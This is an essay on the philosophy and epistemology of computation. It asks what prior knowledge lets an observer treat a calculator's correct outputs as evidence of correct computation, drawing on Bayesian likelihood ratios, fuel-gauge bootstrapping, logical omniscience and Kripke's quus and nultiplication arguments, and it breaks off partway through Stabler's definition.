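# What an observer must already know to read a computer's correct outputs as evidence of correct computation

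## What does it mean to see that a computer got something right?

Someone types 2+2 into a pocket calculator, sees 4 on the screen, and says that the calculator added correctly. This judgement relies on knowledge that is easy to overlook. The person had to know that the shape on the screen is a numeral and which number it stands for, that the key with a cross on it is for adding, and that two and two make four. Without that knowledge, they would have seen only a few key presses and then a pattern of light.

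Software engineers must judge whether a computer got something right when they test programs. Mathematicians must do the same when a computer checks a proof, as must people who grade AI systems when the answers go beyond anything they could have written themselves. Philosophers of computation care about this judgement because they want to know what makes a physical object a computer. According to one argument that applies to all these cases, correct outputs cannot show by themselves that a machine computes correctly, because only an observer who already knows what the machine is for and what it ought to print can see that they are correct.

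### Right outputs and right processes

*Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (Rapaport, 2019) uses "function" to mean a set of input-output pairs. Addition pairs (2, 2) with 4, (2, 3) with 5, and so on without end. An algorithm is a procedure described in enough detail that a person or machine can carry it out without judgement. Counting upwards one at a time and adding in columns with a carry are different algorithms for addition. A machine's intended function is the rule from inputs to outputs that people want it to follow. A specification states that rule, and people judge the outputs right or wrong against it.

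Calculators contain voltages and lights, not numbers. An encoding is the rule by which people read such physical states as numbers, words or truth values. Horsman and colleagues, in *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), describe a computation as beginning when someone encodes data into a physical system and ending when someone decodes the system's final state. In symbols, let E(x) be the physical state that stands for the input x, H the change that the machine's physics makes to that state, D the reading of the result, and f the intended function. The output for x is correct when

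D(H(E(x))) = f(x).

*How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020) points out that the choice of encoding is free, since swapping every zero and one in an ordinary computer's binary code gives another usable code. Suppose a machine is asked for 2+2 and answers with three lights, which show on, off, off. If "on" means one, the lights read 100, which is binary for 4, but if "on" means zero, they read 011, which is 3. An observer who does not know the convention cannot tell whether the answer is right.

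A person can also make a mistake when the machine does not. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) distinguishes between how someone uses a computer and how the computer performs, and the user's problem is solved only if both are correct. If someone means to type 2+2 but types 2+3 and gets 5, the calculator has performed correctly, but the person has used it incorrectly.

A computer can produce a correct output without computing correctly. An output is correct if it matches the specification for the given input, however it was produced. Correct computation is a process that reliably carries out the intended function, including for inputs that nobody has tried. For example, someone who looks at a clock that stopped at three will read the correct time if it happens to be three o'clock, even though the clock isn't keeping time. A second look at ten past three would show that it has stopped.

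Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Artificial Addition* has a less obvious case. Yudkowsky imagines a world in which pocket calculators run on a giant table of sums that experts have typed in by hand, for numbers from zero to a hundred. Many philosophers in that world argue that the machines only simulate addition. The table would have 10,201 entries, and if the experts made no slips, every one would be right. Whether this is correct computation depends on the intended function. If people want sums of numbers up to a hundred, looking them up is a reliable way to get them. If they want addition in general, the machine fails at 101+1. (An eight-digit calculator runs out too, only later, so a careful specification of one would state the range.)

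### The argument, and a quarrel about a calculator

With these terms the argument can go into steps:

1. The onlooker observes only a physical event, such as a pattern of light after some key presses.
2. To read the pattern as an answer, the onlooker must know the encoding.
3. To call the answer right, the onlooker must know the intended function and what it gives for this input.
4. The pattern of light does not supply any of that knowledge.
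5. So the onlooker can see that the output is correct only with the help of knowledge from elsewhere.
6. So correct outputs are no evidence of correct computation in their own right. They show only that the machine agrees with what the onlooker already believed.

For 2+2 everything up to step 5 is hard to fault. Step 6 is a much bigger claim, and it does not obviously follow.

A version of the dispute took place in 2011 on the discussion forum LessWrong, under the post "Syntacticism" by the user Ec429. Ec429 held that what follows from given axioms by given rules is a fact that does not depend on any mind or machine working it out. Another user, Zetetic, was not convinced, and found it clear only that a physical system set up in a certain way will very probably end in a state that people recognise as output. Zetetic suggested that certain patterns of light may just strike us as the correct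 answer.

Ec429 replied that other patterns strike us as the wrong answer, and that whenever somebody builds a calculator that shows 5 for 2+2, it turns out to have a wiring fault. Ec429 asked whether Zetetic could name any machine that a reasonable person would agree does arithmetic, but which gives a different answer from ours for 2+2. Zetetic could not, and thought this was because we count a calculator as correct "only if it fulfills our expectations of it". Anyone who met such a machine would decide that it needed fixing, and would call it an implementation of arithmetic once it showed 4 for 2+2, and not before.

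Ec429 answered by imagining a machine that gets only 2+2 wrong, which someone fixes by adding a trap that detects this one question and prints 4. Ec429 did not think that person would claim to have made the machine implement arithmetic.

The example is slightly weaker than it looks. If 2+2 was the only sum the machine got wrong, the patched machine gets every sum right, and the only remaining complaint is that its algorithm is ugly. A machine whose answers are always one too high is a better example. After a patch for 2+2, it shows 4 for that sum but still shows 6 for 2+3, and nobody would say that it adds. A correct answer to the one sum the onlooker happened to check is therefore not enough, and "then and only then" was too strong.

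Zetetic replied that the machine under discussion looks enough like a sound one to fool a reasonable expert. The expert would trust it less after seeing the fault, but might repair it, find nothing else wrong, and conclude that the machine would probably work from then on. It seems right that a sensible expert would believe this. But the expert's confidence would then rest on the search for other faults as well as on seeing the machine give the expected answer to one sum.

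Zetetic also gave an example that is in tension with the slogan. Zetetic said we want calculators to extend what we can infer about the world, as when we use a car's mass of 1,000 kilograms and its speed of 200 kilometres per hour to work out whether it would knock down a given wall. Someone who needs a calculator for this doesn't expect a particular number, only that the machine will follow the rule. If "our expectations" means this kind of expectation, Zetetic is saying little more than that a correct machine meets its specification. The remark is false of nearly every use of a calculator if the phrase means answers we already know.

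### Three claims that are easy to run together

Ec429 and Zetetic disagreed in the LessWrong thread partly because they were not always arguing about the same thing. Ec429 was mostly defending the independence of arithmetic. Yudkowsky defends it too, in *Math is Subjunctively Objective*, by imagining that a burst of neutrinos hits his neurons and makes him picture two dots and three dots as six. He would then say that 2+3 is 6, but he would be wrong, because altering his brain can't change arithmetic any more than tampering with a calculator can. Zetetic's remarks were more about when people are prepared to call a machine an adder. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's view of arithmetic and still wonder whether a particular machine adds.

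The numbered argument can be taken to support at least three claims about the box. The most modest is that people need some prior knowledge to recognise that an output is correct. The second is that outputs count for or against correct computation only for someone who has such knowledge. The boldest is that there is no fact about what a machine computes apart from its observers.

The recognition claim is close to obvious, but it does not imply that there is no fact to recognize. Someone who knows no Finnish cannot tell whether a Finnish sentence is grammatical, but that doesn't affect whether it is. Rapaport tells a story that makes the same point about computing. In 1992, he had to learn to use a spreadsheet before teaching a course for students who were afraid of computers. His teaching assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells, then type an equals sign in a third cell and click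 on the first two. He followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding two integers. Until she told him, he could not have judged whether the third cell was right, yet the spreadsheet did the same thing before she explained it as after.

A defender of the bolder view could reply that the assistant and the people who wrote the spreadsheet knew what the cells were for, so the computation may have depended on them even though it did not depend on Rapaport. In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman and colleagues take a position in between. They hold that nothing computes unless some entity encodes data into it and decodes data out of it. But they treat the presence of such an entity as an objective fact, which does not require anyone to intend to compute or to have any attitude towards the device. An outsider could therefore be mistaken about whether a device is computing.

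Having evidence that a machine added correctly is different from being able to judge that it did. Evidence comes in degrees, and a person may have some long before they can make that judgment. For example, a stranger who knows nothing about two boxes from different makers can notice that both always light up in the same way when given the same key presses. That is a reason to think both are doing something orderly, even if the stranger could not say what.

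### What an onlooker might know

"Prior knowledge" covers several different things, and the person at the calculator had most of them at once:

- The encoding: which marks or lights stand for which numbers.
- The intended function. The result 4 fits addition, but two times two and two squared are also 4, so the output alone does not settle which of these the key is for.
- Particular answers, such as that 2+2 is 4.
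- A way of checking answers without knowing them in advance.
- The machine's design or its record: how the circuit works, say, or that this calculator has been reliable for years.

To judge that a computer "multiplied correctly", an observer seems to need to know the encoding and the intended function. The other three can stand in for one another, so step 3 of the argument needs loosening. The abstract of a talk, *What do calculators tell us about meaning?* (2024), begins with a speaker who learns from a calculator that 245 × 46 = 11,270. The speaker has no known answer to compare with the screen, but can check the result by dividing 11,270 by 46, which gives back 245. An old schoolroom method, casting out nines, is quicker. Add up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. This gives 2 for 245 and 1 for 46, and their product, 2, matches the 2 that 11,270 gives. The method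 is fallible, since 11,720 would also pass, but it catches many slips and doesn't require knowing the product.

Most people do not do even this. They rely on the calculator's record, and those who know enough to catch an error may not use that knowledge. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to give college students wrong answers to some problems, in one study by adding 15% to the true result. They then looked at whether students showed suspicion by saying that something was off, overriding the answer, or redoing the calculation. Their subtitle calls the experiment a demonstration of "uncritical calculator usage".

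### Where the standard comes from

Seeing that a computer got something right assumes that there is something for the output to match. In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) asks what turns a piece of mathematics into a standard for a machine. His example is the greatest common divisor. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y, written Gcd(x, y, z), if z divides both and no larger number does. This definition has no bearing on any program until some agent gives it what Turner calls "normative governance" over one, that is, decides that the program ought to agree with it.

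The program Turner has in mind is Euclid's method. Divide x by y and take the remainder. As long as the remainder is not zero, put y in the place of x and the remainder in the place of y, and divide again. When the remainder reaches zero, print y. For 18 and 12 the first remainder is 6, dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, and the program prints 6. Write P(x, y, z) for "given x and y, the program prints z". Then the program is correct if

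for all x, y and z: if P(x, y, z), then Gcd(x, y, z).

The condition covers all numbers, so the output 6 for 18 and 12 is only one instance and cannot establish it. (A program that never printed anything would also satisfy the condition, so computer scientists usually prove separately that a program finishes.) A proof can establish the condition for the program as a mathematical object, but Turner argues that for a physical machine running the program, it becomes an empirical statement that only experiment can support. Even then, each run tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware along with the program.

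Now suppose that someone who does not know the programming language finds the same program on a sheet of paper and wonders what it does. They find a way to run it, try various inputs, and guess that it computes the greatest common divisor. The definition, the program and the outputs are the same as before, but the definition now serves as a theory of the program. If an output does not fit, this person concludes that the guess was wrong and changes the theory, whereas the engineer who adopted the definition as a specification concludes that the program is wrong and changes the program.

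The same statement can pass from one role to the other. When developers interview clients to find out what a system should do, they build a theory of what the clients want, which they revise when it is wrong. Once everyone agrees, they use the same text to judge whether the software is correct. Turner, borrowing from Wittgenstein, says that an empirical proposition has "hardened into a rule".

In a reply to an earlier book of Turner's, Rapaport denies that programs need purposes. He argues that a program that performs arbitrary arithmetic for no reason is still a program, and that one intended to compute one function but which computes another is still a perfectly good expression of an algorithm. This conflicts with Turner less than it seems to, because Rapaport's examples show that a program can exist and run without a specification, but not that it can be right or wrong without one. The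 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* takes a position much like Turner's, saying that without a definition serving as the specification, the question of whether a device works would be moot. It adds that carrying out arithmetic by accident does not make an object a calculator.

It is less clear what it takes to adopt a standard. If adopting one is only a state of mind, it is hard to see how that state could govern a machine, and Saul Kripke raised a doubt about whether anything in a person's mind settles that they meant addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors an answer drawn from David Pears's commentary on Wittgenstein, that a person who acts intentionally must know what they are doing and know when they have succeeded. On this account, people show that they have adopted a definition as a specification by appealing to it when someone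 asks whether the machine works.

The people who decide what a computer's symbols mean need not include the observer. A calculator's manufacturer, not the person who types 2+2, decided that the key with the cross is for addition, and most users rely on that decision without having read any specification. Someone who never learned to multiply can own a calculator that multiplies wrongly and not know it.

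## When does an output count as evidence that the machine works?

The last step of the argument about the calculator is that correct outputs are not, in their own right, evidence of correct computation. Probability theory offers a way to check this step because it defines exactly when one thing is evidence for another. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is.

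Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a change of opinion. Call a calculator sound if it computes sums correctly and faulty if it does not. Write P(sound) for how probable someone thinks it is that the calculator is sound, and P(output | sound) for how probable a given output would be if it were. After seeing the output, that person should think the calculator sound with probability

P(sound | output) = P(output | sound) × P(sound) / P(output).

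The same equation holds for "faulty". Dividing one by the other removes P(output) and leaves a rule that is easier to use:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

If someone starts at even odds and the likelihood ratio is 10, their odds become 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11. If the ratio is 1, their odds don't change.

### One display and three observers

Suppose a calculator has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound calculator always shows the right sum. A faulty one shows the right sum 10% of the time and otherwise shows one of 99 wrong numbers at random, so each wrong number has a probability of 0.9/99, or about 0.009. Someone types 57+68 and the display shows 125. Anna, Ben and Chloe are watching. All three can read the numerals and know that the calculator is meant to add.

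Anna knows that the sum is 125. A sound calculator would always show that number and a faulty one would show it with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.1 = 10. When the calculator shows 125, Anna raises her probability that it is sound from 0.5 to 10/11, or about 0.91.

Ben can't add numbers of this size and considers 100 answers, including 125, equally likely. If the calculator is sound, it shows 125 only if that is the sum, which for Ben has a probability of 0.01. If it is faulty, it might show 125 because that is the sum and the machine got it right (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001), or because the sum is something else and the machine showed 125 by mistake (0.99 × 0.9/99 = 0.009). These probabilities also add up to 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Ben's probability that the calculator is sound stays at 0.5.

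Ben does learn something about addition, though. Before looking, he expected the calculator to be right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The chance that the sum is 125 and the display shows it is therefore 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055, and the chance of seeing 125 at all is 0.01. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.55. Ben's probability that 57+68 is 125 has risen from 0.01 to 0.55, which is just the probability he already gave to the calculator being right.

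Chloe knows only that an odd number plus an even number is odd, so she has 50 candidate sums, each with probability 0.02. A sound calculator shows 125 with probability 0.02, and a faulty one with probability 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9/99, or about 0.011. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which raises her probability that the calculator is sound to about 0.65. It rises this much because a faulty calculator would have shown an even number 45% of the time, and she would have known that was wrong. Her probability that the sum is 125 also rises, from 0.02 to 0.71.

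An observer can test the machine against an answer they know or learn the answer from a machine they trust, and Chloe does some of each. How much evidence an output gives about the machine depends on how much the observer knows. The argument's conclusion is right about Ben but wrong about Anna. The calculator's agreement with what Anna already believed is evidence that it works, because a faulty one would have agreed with her only one time in ten.

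Even Ben is less stuck than he looks. His ratio came out at exactly 1 because the wrong answers of a faulty calculator were spread evenly over the other numbers. Suppose instead that when a faulty calculator fails, it shows a blank screen. Then it shows 125 with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, against 0.01 for a sound one, and Ben moves to 0.91 without knowing any sums at all. Or suppose that the faults are as before, with a fresh random error at each attempt, and Ben types 57+68 a second time and sees 125 again. A sound calculator would do this with probability 0.01, and a faulty one with a probability of about 0.00018. The ratio is 55, which takes Ben to 0.98. What he needs is some knowledge of how faulty calculators behave, and the right answer is only one way of putting such knowledge to use. (If the fault were a crossed wire that gave the same wrong answer every time, typing the sum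 again would do nothing for him.)

Yudkowsky considers two calculators that we know have the same circuit diagram. We can predict that they will show the same result for 19 × 103 without seeing the diagram or working out the product. Once one of them shows 1957, we expect the other to show it too, and we also expect to count 1,957 pebbles in a rectangle of 19 by 103. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that "correct" means more than "popular among calculators", since someone who calls 1957 correct is making a prediction about pebbles as well as about other calculators. However, two machines with the same diagram would share any mistake in the design, so their agreement is better evidence against a loose wire than against a bad design. Counting pebbles can reveal a design mistake because the count doesn't depend on the circuit.

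### What a run of correct answers shows

If Anna tries a second sum and the calculator gets it right, the odds go to 100 to 1, and after a third they are 1,000 to 1. The odds rise quickly because the imagined fault is so severe. A calculator that goes wrong on one sum in a thousand passes a test with probability 0.999, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001, and Anna would need about 2,300 passes to raise the odds tenfold, as a single pass did before.

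Often nobody knows what kind of fault to expect. Testers can still put a limit on how often a machine fails. Suppose that it fails on a fraction p of inputs and that someone picks n inputs at random. The machine passes all n tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A machine that fails on 3/n of inputs has a chance of about e⁻³, or 0.05, of passing n tests on inputs chosen independently at random. So if a machine passes all n tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs. For 300 tests, the limit is 1%. "95% confidence" means that a machine with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had at most about a 5% chance of passing all 300. It does not mean a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the tester thought beforehand.

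A calculator that accepts two eight-digit numbers has about 10¹⁶ sums to get right, so 300 passes are compatible with its getting one percent of them, or a hundred trillion, wrong. The one percent limit also applies only to inputs picked in the same way as the tested ones. If the tester takes sums from a school exercise book, even Yudkowsky's table of sums up to a hundred will pass every time. No number of passes can distinguish addition from another function that gives the same answers on every tested input. Someone also has to check each of the 300 answers, which Anna could do and Ben could not.

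### Checking a gauge against itself

It may seem that Ben could avoid this problem. He reads 125 on the display, comes to believe that the sum is 125, and then notices that the display matches the sum. If he does this for 300 sums, he has a record of 300 matches.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. In Jonathan Vogel's standard example, a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so. When it reads full, for example, she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After many such readings she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel meant this as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her reasoning are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems bound to say that she has learned that the gauge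 works, which almost everyone denies.

The problem can arise without generalising from past readings. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading is then enough for her to "confirm", by deduction alone, that it is always right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports Stewart Cohen's argument that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable.

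James Van Cleve concludes that we have to choose between allowing some bootstrapping and knowing almost nothing. We could rule out bootstrapping by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But to find that out, they would need to know that some of its results are true, and they could learn this only from the source itself or from another source whose reliability they would also have to know first.

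Several philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning without going that far. Titelbaum argues that she is conducting a "no-lose investigation". She starts with no justification for thinking that the gauge is reliable, and she knows that her investigation could not justify her in thinking it unreliable. But if bootstrapping works, she also knows that she will end up justified in thinking the gauge reliable if it is. Titelbaum compares her to a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. Even if all the stories he hears are true, it would be absurd for the king to think that they confirmed the rumour, because he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

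For anyone who reasons with probabilities, this diagnosis follows from the arithmetic. Before looking at the display, Anna has a 0.55 chance of seeing 125, which would raise her confidence that the machine works to 0.91, and a 0.45 chance of seeing something else, which would lower it to 0. The weighted average is 0.5, where she began, because Bayes' rule always makes the average of the possible new probabilities equal to the old one. An investigation that could not lower someone's confidence therefore cannot raise it either. Ben would stay at 0.5 whichever of the hundred numbers came up. His confidence that the display matched the sum would also stay at 0.55, so if he recorded a match, he would be treating 0.55 as certainty for no reason.

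Jonathan Weisberg attributes the mistake to "epistemic feedback", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes as drawing intermediate conclusions from premises and then using them to support the final conclusion better than the premises did. The probability that the calculator is sound is 0.5 given the display alone, and 0.91 given the display and the fact that the sum is 125. Ben got the sum from the display, so he is not entitled to the higher probability until he gets the sum from another source.

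Other philosophers change the theory of justification. One can deny that whatever follows from justified beliefs is itself justified, so that Roxanne may be justified in believing each match but not in concluding that the gauge is reliable. One can also require, as Robert Nozick did, that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it were false. Roxanne fails this condition because she would have believed in her gauge even if it had been systematically wrong, but much ordinary knowledge from past experience seems to fail it too. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to rely on a few basic sources, such as perception, without evidence. Nobody would extend that to a fuel gauge, so on Wright's view Roxanne has to check the gauge before she can learn from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wright's view seems to show only that relying on such sources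 is practical, which a sceptic need not deny.

In everyday cases, Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, and Ben can ask Anna. We have no such check on eyesight, memory and reasoning taken together, and that is where the choice Van Cleve describes is hard. Roxanne may not even need the dipstick, because the pattern of readings can be informative. If the gauge showed a full tank after a week of driving without refueling, she could tell it was faulty. To rule this out, Titelbaum has to add that Roxanne's brother might drive the car or put in some fuel every day before she looks.

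### An observer who already knows every sum

Ben and Chloe have been breaking the rules of probability theory as textbooks usually state them. Ben gave "57+68 is 125" a probability of 0.01, although it follows from principles of arithmetic that he presumably doesn't doubt. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why this is a problem. Someone who knows what program a computer is running might be unsure of its output because they haven't seen the input, or because they know the input but haven't worked out the result, as when the program finds whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. Bayes' rule deals well with an unseen input, but it leaves no room for doubt about the digit. The laws of probability forbid anyone to be less sure of a statement than of something that implies it, and 1+1=2 implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is in fact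 a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1+1=2.

This is the requirement of logical omniscience. An observer who met it would be in Anna's position for every sum, however long, because they would already know the answer. They could learn only about the machine from a calculator's outputs. The usual theory therefore describes testing a calculator rather well, but it leaves out the reason people buy one, which is to find answers they don't already know.

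Ian Hacking proposed a way to relax the requirement in 1967, and *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops it. One standard argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together lose money in every possible situation. Hacking noticed that the argument depends on which situations count as possible. If only the logically possible ones count, Ben is irrational, since 57+68 is 125 in all of them. Hacking counts every situation that the person has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or other means. Ben has not ruled out that the sum is 126, so he can bet accordingly without being foolish. Pettigrew describes a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is unsure of a complicated formula that is a logical truth. The student becomes surer with each row of the table, and it would be odd to call that irrational.

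On this account, Ben learns from doing a sum much as he learns from looking at a screen, because both rule out possibilities. Suppose that after seeing 125 he works out with a pencil that 57+68 is 125. This rules out the other 99 answers, and his confidence that the calculator is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.91. He has observed nothing new about the calculator, but the output he saw earlier has become evidence about it because he now knows the correct answer. Pettigrew still holds that logical omniscience is a fair demand on an ideal agent, one with no limits on memory or computing power. For the rest of us, whether ignorance of a logical truth is a fault depends on whether finding it out would have been worth the effort.

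Hacking's proposal allows Ben to be unsure of the sum but doesn't specify how unsure he should be, and his hundred equally likely answers were an assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues try to fill this gap by imagining a market with a share for every mathematical statement. Each share pays one dollar if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Trading goes on while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner's probabilities are acceptable if no trader who calculates by a reasonably fast method, and can lose only a limited amount, could make unlimited profits from the prices over time.

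The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard and proves that meeting it has many consequences. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. If a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the algorithm eventually assigns high probability to this before each run finishes. A reasoner using it could therefore doubt an output outside that range without knowing the correct one. Chloe has this kind of knowledge, and the proof shows that a reasoner can acquire it systematically. But the guarantees concern the long run, so they don't give a particular probability for Ben to assign to an answer to 57+68 this afternoon. Garrabrant and colleagues also call the algorithm impractical.

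### Reading an answer and working it out

If reading a screen and doing a sum both rule out possibilities, do they give the same kind of knowledge? Vladimir Nesov devised a thought experiment about this. You are taking a test that asks whether Q is an even number, where Q is a formula too complicated for you to work out. You have an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It shows "even", so you are 99% sure that Q is even and write that down. Then Omega, an all-powerful and trustworthy being, asks you to consider the situation in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula. You must decide which answer Omega should write on the test sheet in that situation.

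If you had to settle on a policy before looking at the calculator, knowing that Omega comes only when the display shows "even", you should have Omega write "odd" on the other sheet. The calculator is right 99% of the time whether Q is even or odd, so writing "even" on your own sheet and "odd" on the other makes 99% of sheets right on average. Writing "even" on both makes only 50% right, since you had no idea beforehand whether Q was even. The argument for writing "even" on both is that you are now 99% sure that Q is even, and a different display wouldn't change Q. Someone who had proved that Q is even would choose "even" for both sheets without hesitation.

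Nesov accepted this calculation but did not think it explained why something learned from a display should be useful in the situation where one saw it and useless in the other. A partial explanation is that the 99% came from the display, and the display is different in the other situation. There, it would have been as good a reason to believe "odd" as it was to believe "even" here. Keeping 99% confidence in "even" there means relying on the calculator in one situation and ignoring it in the other.

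One reader doubted that there was any other kind of knowledge. The reader argued that a person working out whether 2+2 is even pictures some dots or follows a rule, and so relies on the brain, an "imperfect wetware calculator". Nesov agreed in some sense, but replied that thinking about imperfect procedures still requires using some particular procedure, and at that level one simply carries it out.

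The reader's point applies to Anna, whom we assumed to be certain of her sum. Suppose instead that she added in her head and gives 125 a probability of only 0.95, with the rest spread over the other 99 numbers. If the display shows 125, her probability that the calculator is sound still rises to about 0.91, and her probability that she added correctly rises from 0.95 to over 0.999. If it shows 126, she can no longer be sure that the calculator is faulty, because there is about a 5% chance that it is sound and the mistake is hers.

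## Can a broken adding machine be told from a sound one that computes something else?

Anna considered whether the calculator was sound or faulty, but in both cases she assumed it was meant to add. If it had shown 5 for 57+68, she would have called it faulty. Yet 5 would have been the correct output if the machine was meant to follow a different rule, one that agrees with addition for small numbers and gives 5 for larger ones. Saul Kripke argued that nothing in a machine, taken by itself, makes it a broken adder rather than a sound machine that computes something else.

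Kripke published the argument only as a long footnote in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the 1984 lectures in which he developed it remain unpublished. Buechner, in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), and Burgess, in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016), have set it out from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role, much as a step in a program is, whatever the hardware. Functionalists thought it obvious that a physical machine can run an abstract program, and Kripke attacked that assumption. His 1982 book expounds a sceptical argument that he does not endorse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, but Burgess says that Kripke was giving his own view when he lectured.

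### Multiplication and nultiplication

No real machine gives the product of every pair of numbers, so none meets the natural definition of a multiplying machine. Kripke spent much of the lecture on finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it receives them column by column, because it only has to store whether to carry a one. It can't multiply numbers of arbitrary length, because the amount it has to store grows with the numbers.

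A functionalist might appeal instead to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Kripke thought "Turing program" would be a better name, since it is abstract and hardware has to carry it out. All hardware has limited memory, makes occasional errors and eventually breaks down. A real calculator therefore produces only a finite list of outputs over its lifetime, perhaps with a few wrong answers.

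Many functions fit such a list. Burgess calls one of them nultiplication:

x nult y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N;
x nult y = 0, otherwise.

N is a power of ten much greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. A common estimate for the particles in ordinary matter is around 10⁸⁰, but even N = 10¹⁰⁰ would be too small. A laptop can multiply 10¹⁰⁰ by 1 and would show a one followed by a hundred zeros, where nultiplication with that N gives 0. So let N be 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, which has more digits than the visible universe has particles, so nobody can enter it into a machine that takes ordinary digits.

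Now someone enters 13 × 14 and the machine shows 182. Both functions give 182, and they agree on every other pair of numbers that anyone could enter. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 however many outputs Anna sees, so her odds never change. Testers can usually try an input they are worried about, but nobody can enter the inputs on which these two functions differ.

### What counts as a malfunction

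It is tempting to reply that the machine would have given the right product for N and 1 too, if it had had enough memory and nothing had gone wrong. Burgess regards Kripke's response to this as the most crucial point in the lecture. For something to go wrong in a machine is for the machine not to do what it is supposed to do, and physics has had no place for "supposed to" since the seventeenth century. "This machine is malfunctioning" looks like "this machine is hot", but it is short for "this machine is malfunctioning, considered as an implementation of program T". Once someone has named the program, the longer phrase may well describe a physical condition of the machine. Until then, the same machine can be malfunctioning as a multiplier and working as a nultiplier. (A full statement would also need to say how to read the machine's physical states as numbers, which Burgess sets aside.)

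Even in ordinary household wiring, whether a melted wire is a failure depends on what the wire is for. A lamp cord has failed if its wire melts, but a fuse is designed to melt when the current is too high.

*A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz 2026) discusses a conductor that receives voltage pulses at one end and passes the same number on at the other. It seems to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. Suppose the conductor can carry at most ten pulses, and nothing comes out when someone sends eleven. Ramos-Díaz defines a rival function, "quidentity", which returns small numbers unchanged and returns 0 for larger ones. (His formula puts the break at ten itself, but the example needs it just above ten.) Sending eleven pulses doesn't settle which function the device computes, because someone who thinks it computes identity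 will attribute the silence to a fault or a limit, while someone who thinks it computes quidentity will count it as the right answer. Ramos-Díaz imagines taking the device to a planet where quidentity is the standard rule. The people there consider it an excellent quidentity machine, even though they agree with us about all its physical details.

Buechner describes the problem as circular. We have to idealise a machine's behaviour, setting aside its breakdowns and limits, to find out which function it computes. But we can't tell which events are breakdowns until we know which function it computes.

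### Asking the people who built it

For a calculator, Kripke found an easy way out of the circle by appealing to what its designers intended. He remarked that we rarely notice the problem because people designed the machines we deal with to carry out particular algorithms. Anyone who wants to know whether a blank screen is a fault can look in the manual. This fits Turner's view that a definition becomes a standard for a machine when somebody adopts it as one.

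A designer's intentions determine what a machine is supposed to do, but not what it does. A box of gravel is not a calculator, even if its maker intended it to add. It is also not always clear whose intentions count. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate its function and what competence that user needs, but leaves both questions open. The chip, operating system and application may come from different companies, which may have had different rules in mind for the same circuit.

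The objection that has most troubled philosophers is that the designers' intentions need explaining too. The designers had only ever worked out a finite number of products, so what makes it true that they meant multiplication and not nultiplication? In the 1982 book, Kripke asks this about addition. He defines a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 now answers 125 to "57+68". A sceptic suggests that this person has always meant quus by "plus", so the answer ought to be 5. Everything the person said and did before this answer fits both addition and quus. Remembering the thought "I mean plus" would not help, because the sceptic is asking what "plus" meant.

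If designers have this problem, so does everyone who uses a word with a general meaning, including the sceptic. The problem is therefore no special reason to distrust a calculator. Whatever allows an engineer to mean multiplication by "multiplication" also allows the engineer to build a machine and judge it by whether it multiplies correctly.

### Normal conditions

Edward Stabler, a computer scientist who heard one of Kripke's talks, thought that the standard account of computing could survive without any appeal to designers. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987), he argues that "a very minor and natural elaboration" is enough. Ramos-Díaz quotes the resulting definition. A system computes a function f if there are encodings, In for its input states and Out for its output states, and if physical laws guarantee that, as long as the system operates normally for long enough,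 an input i leads to an output o such that

Out(o) = f(In(i)).

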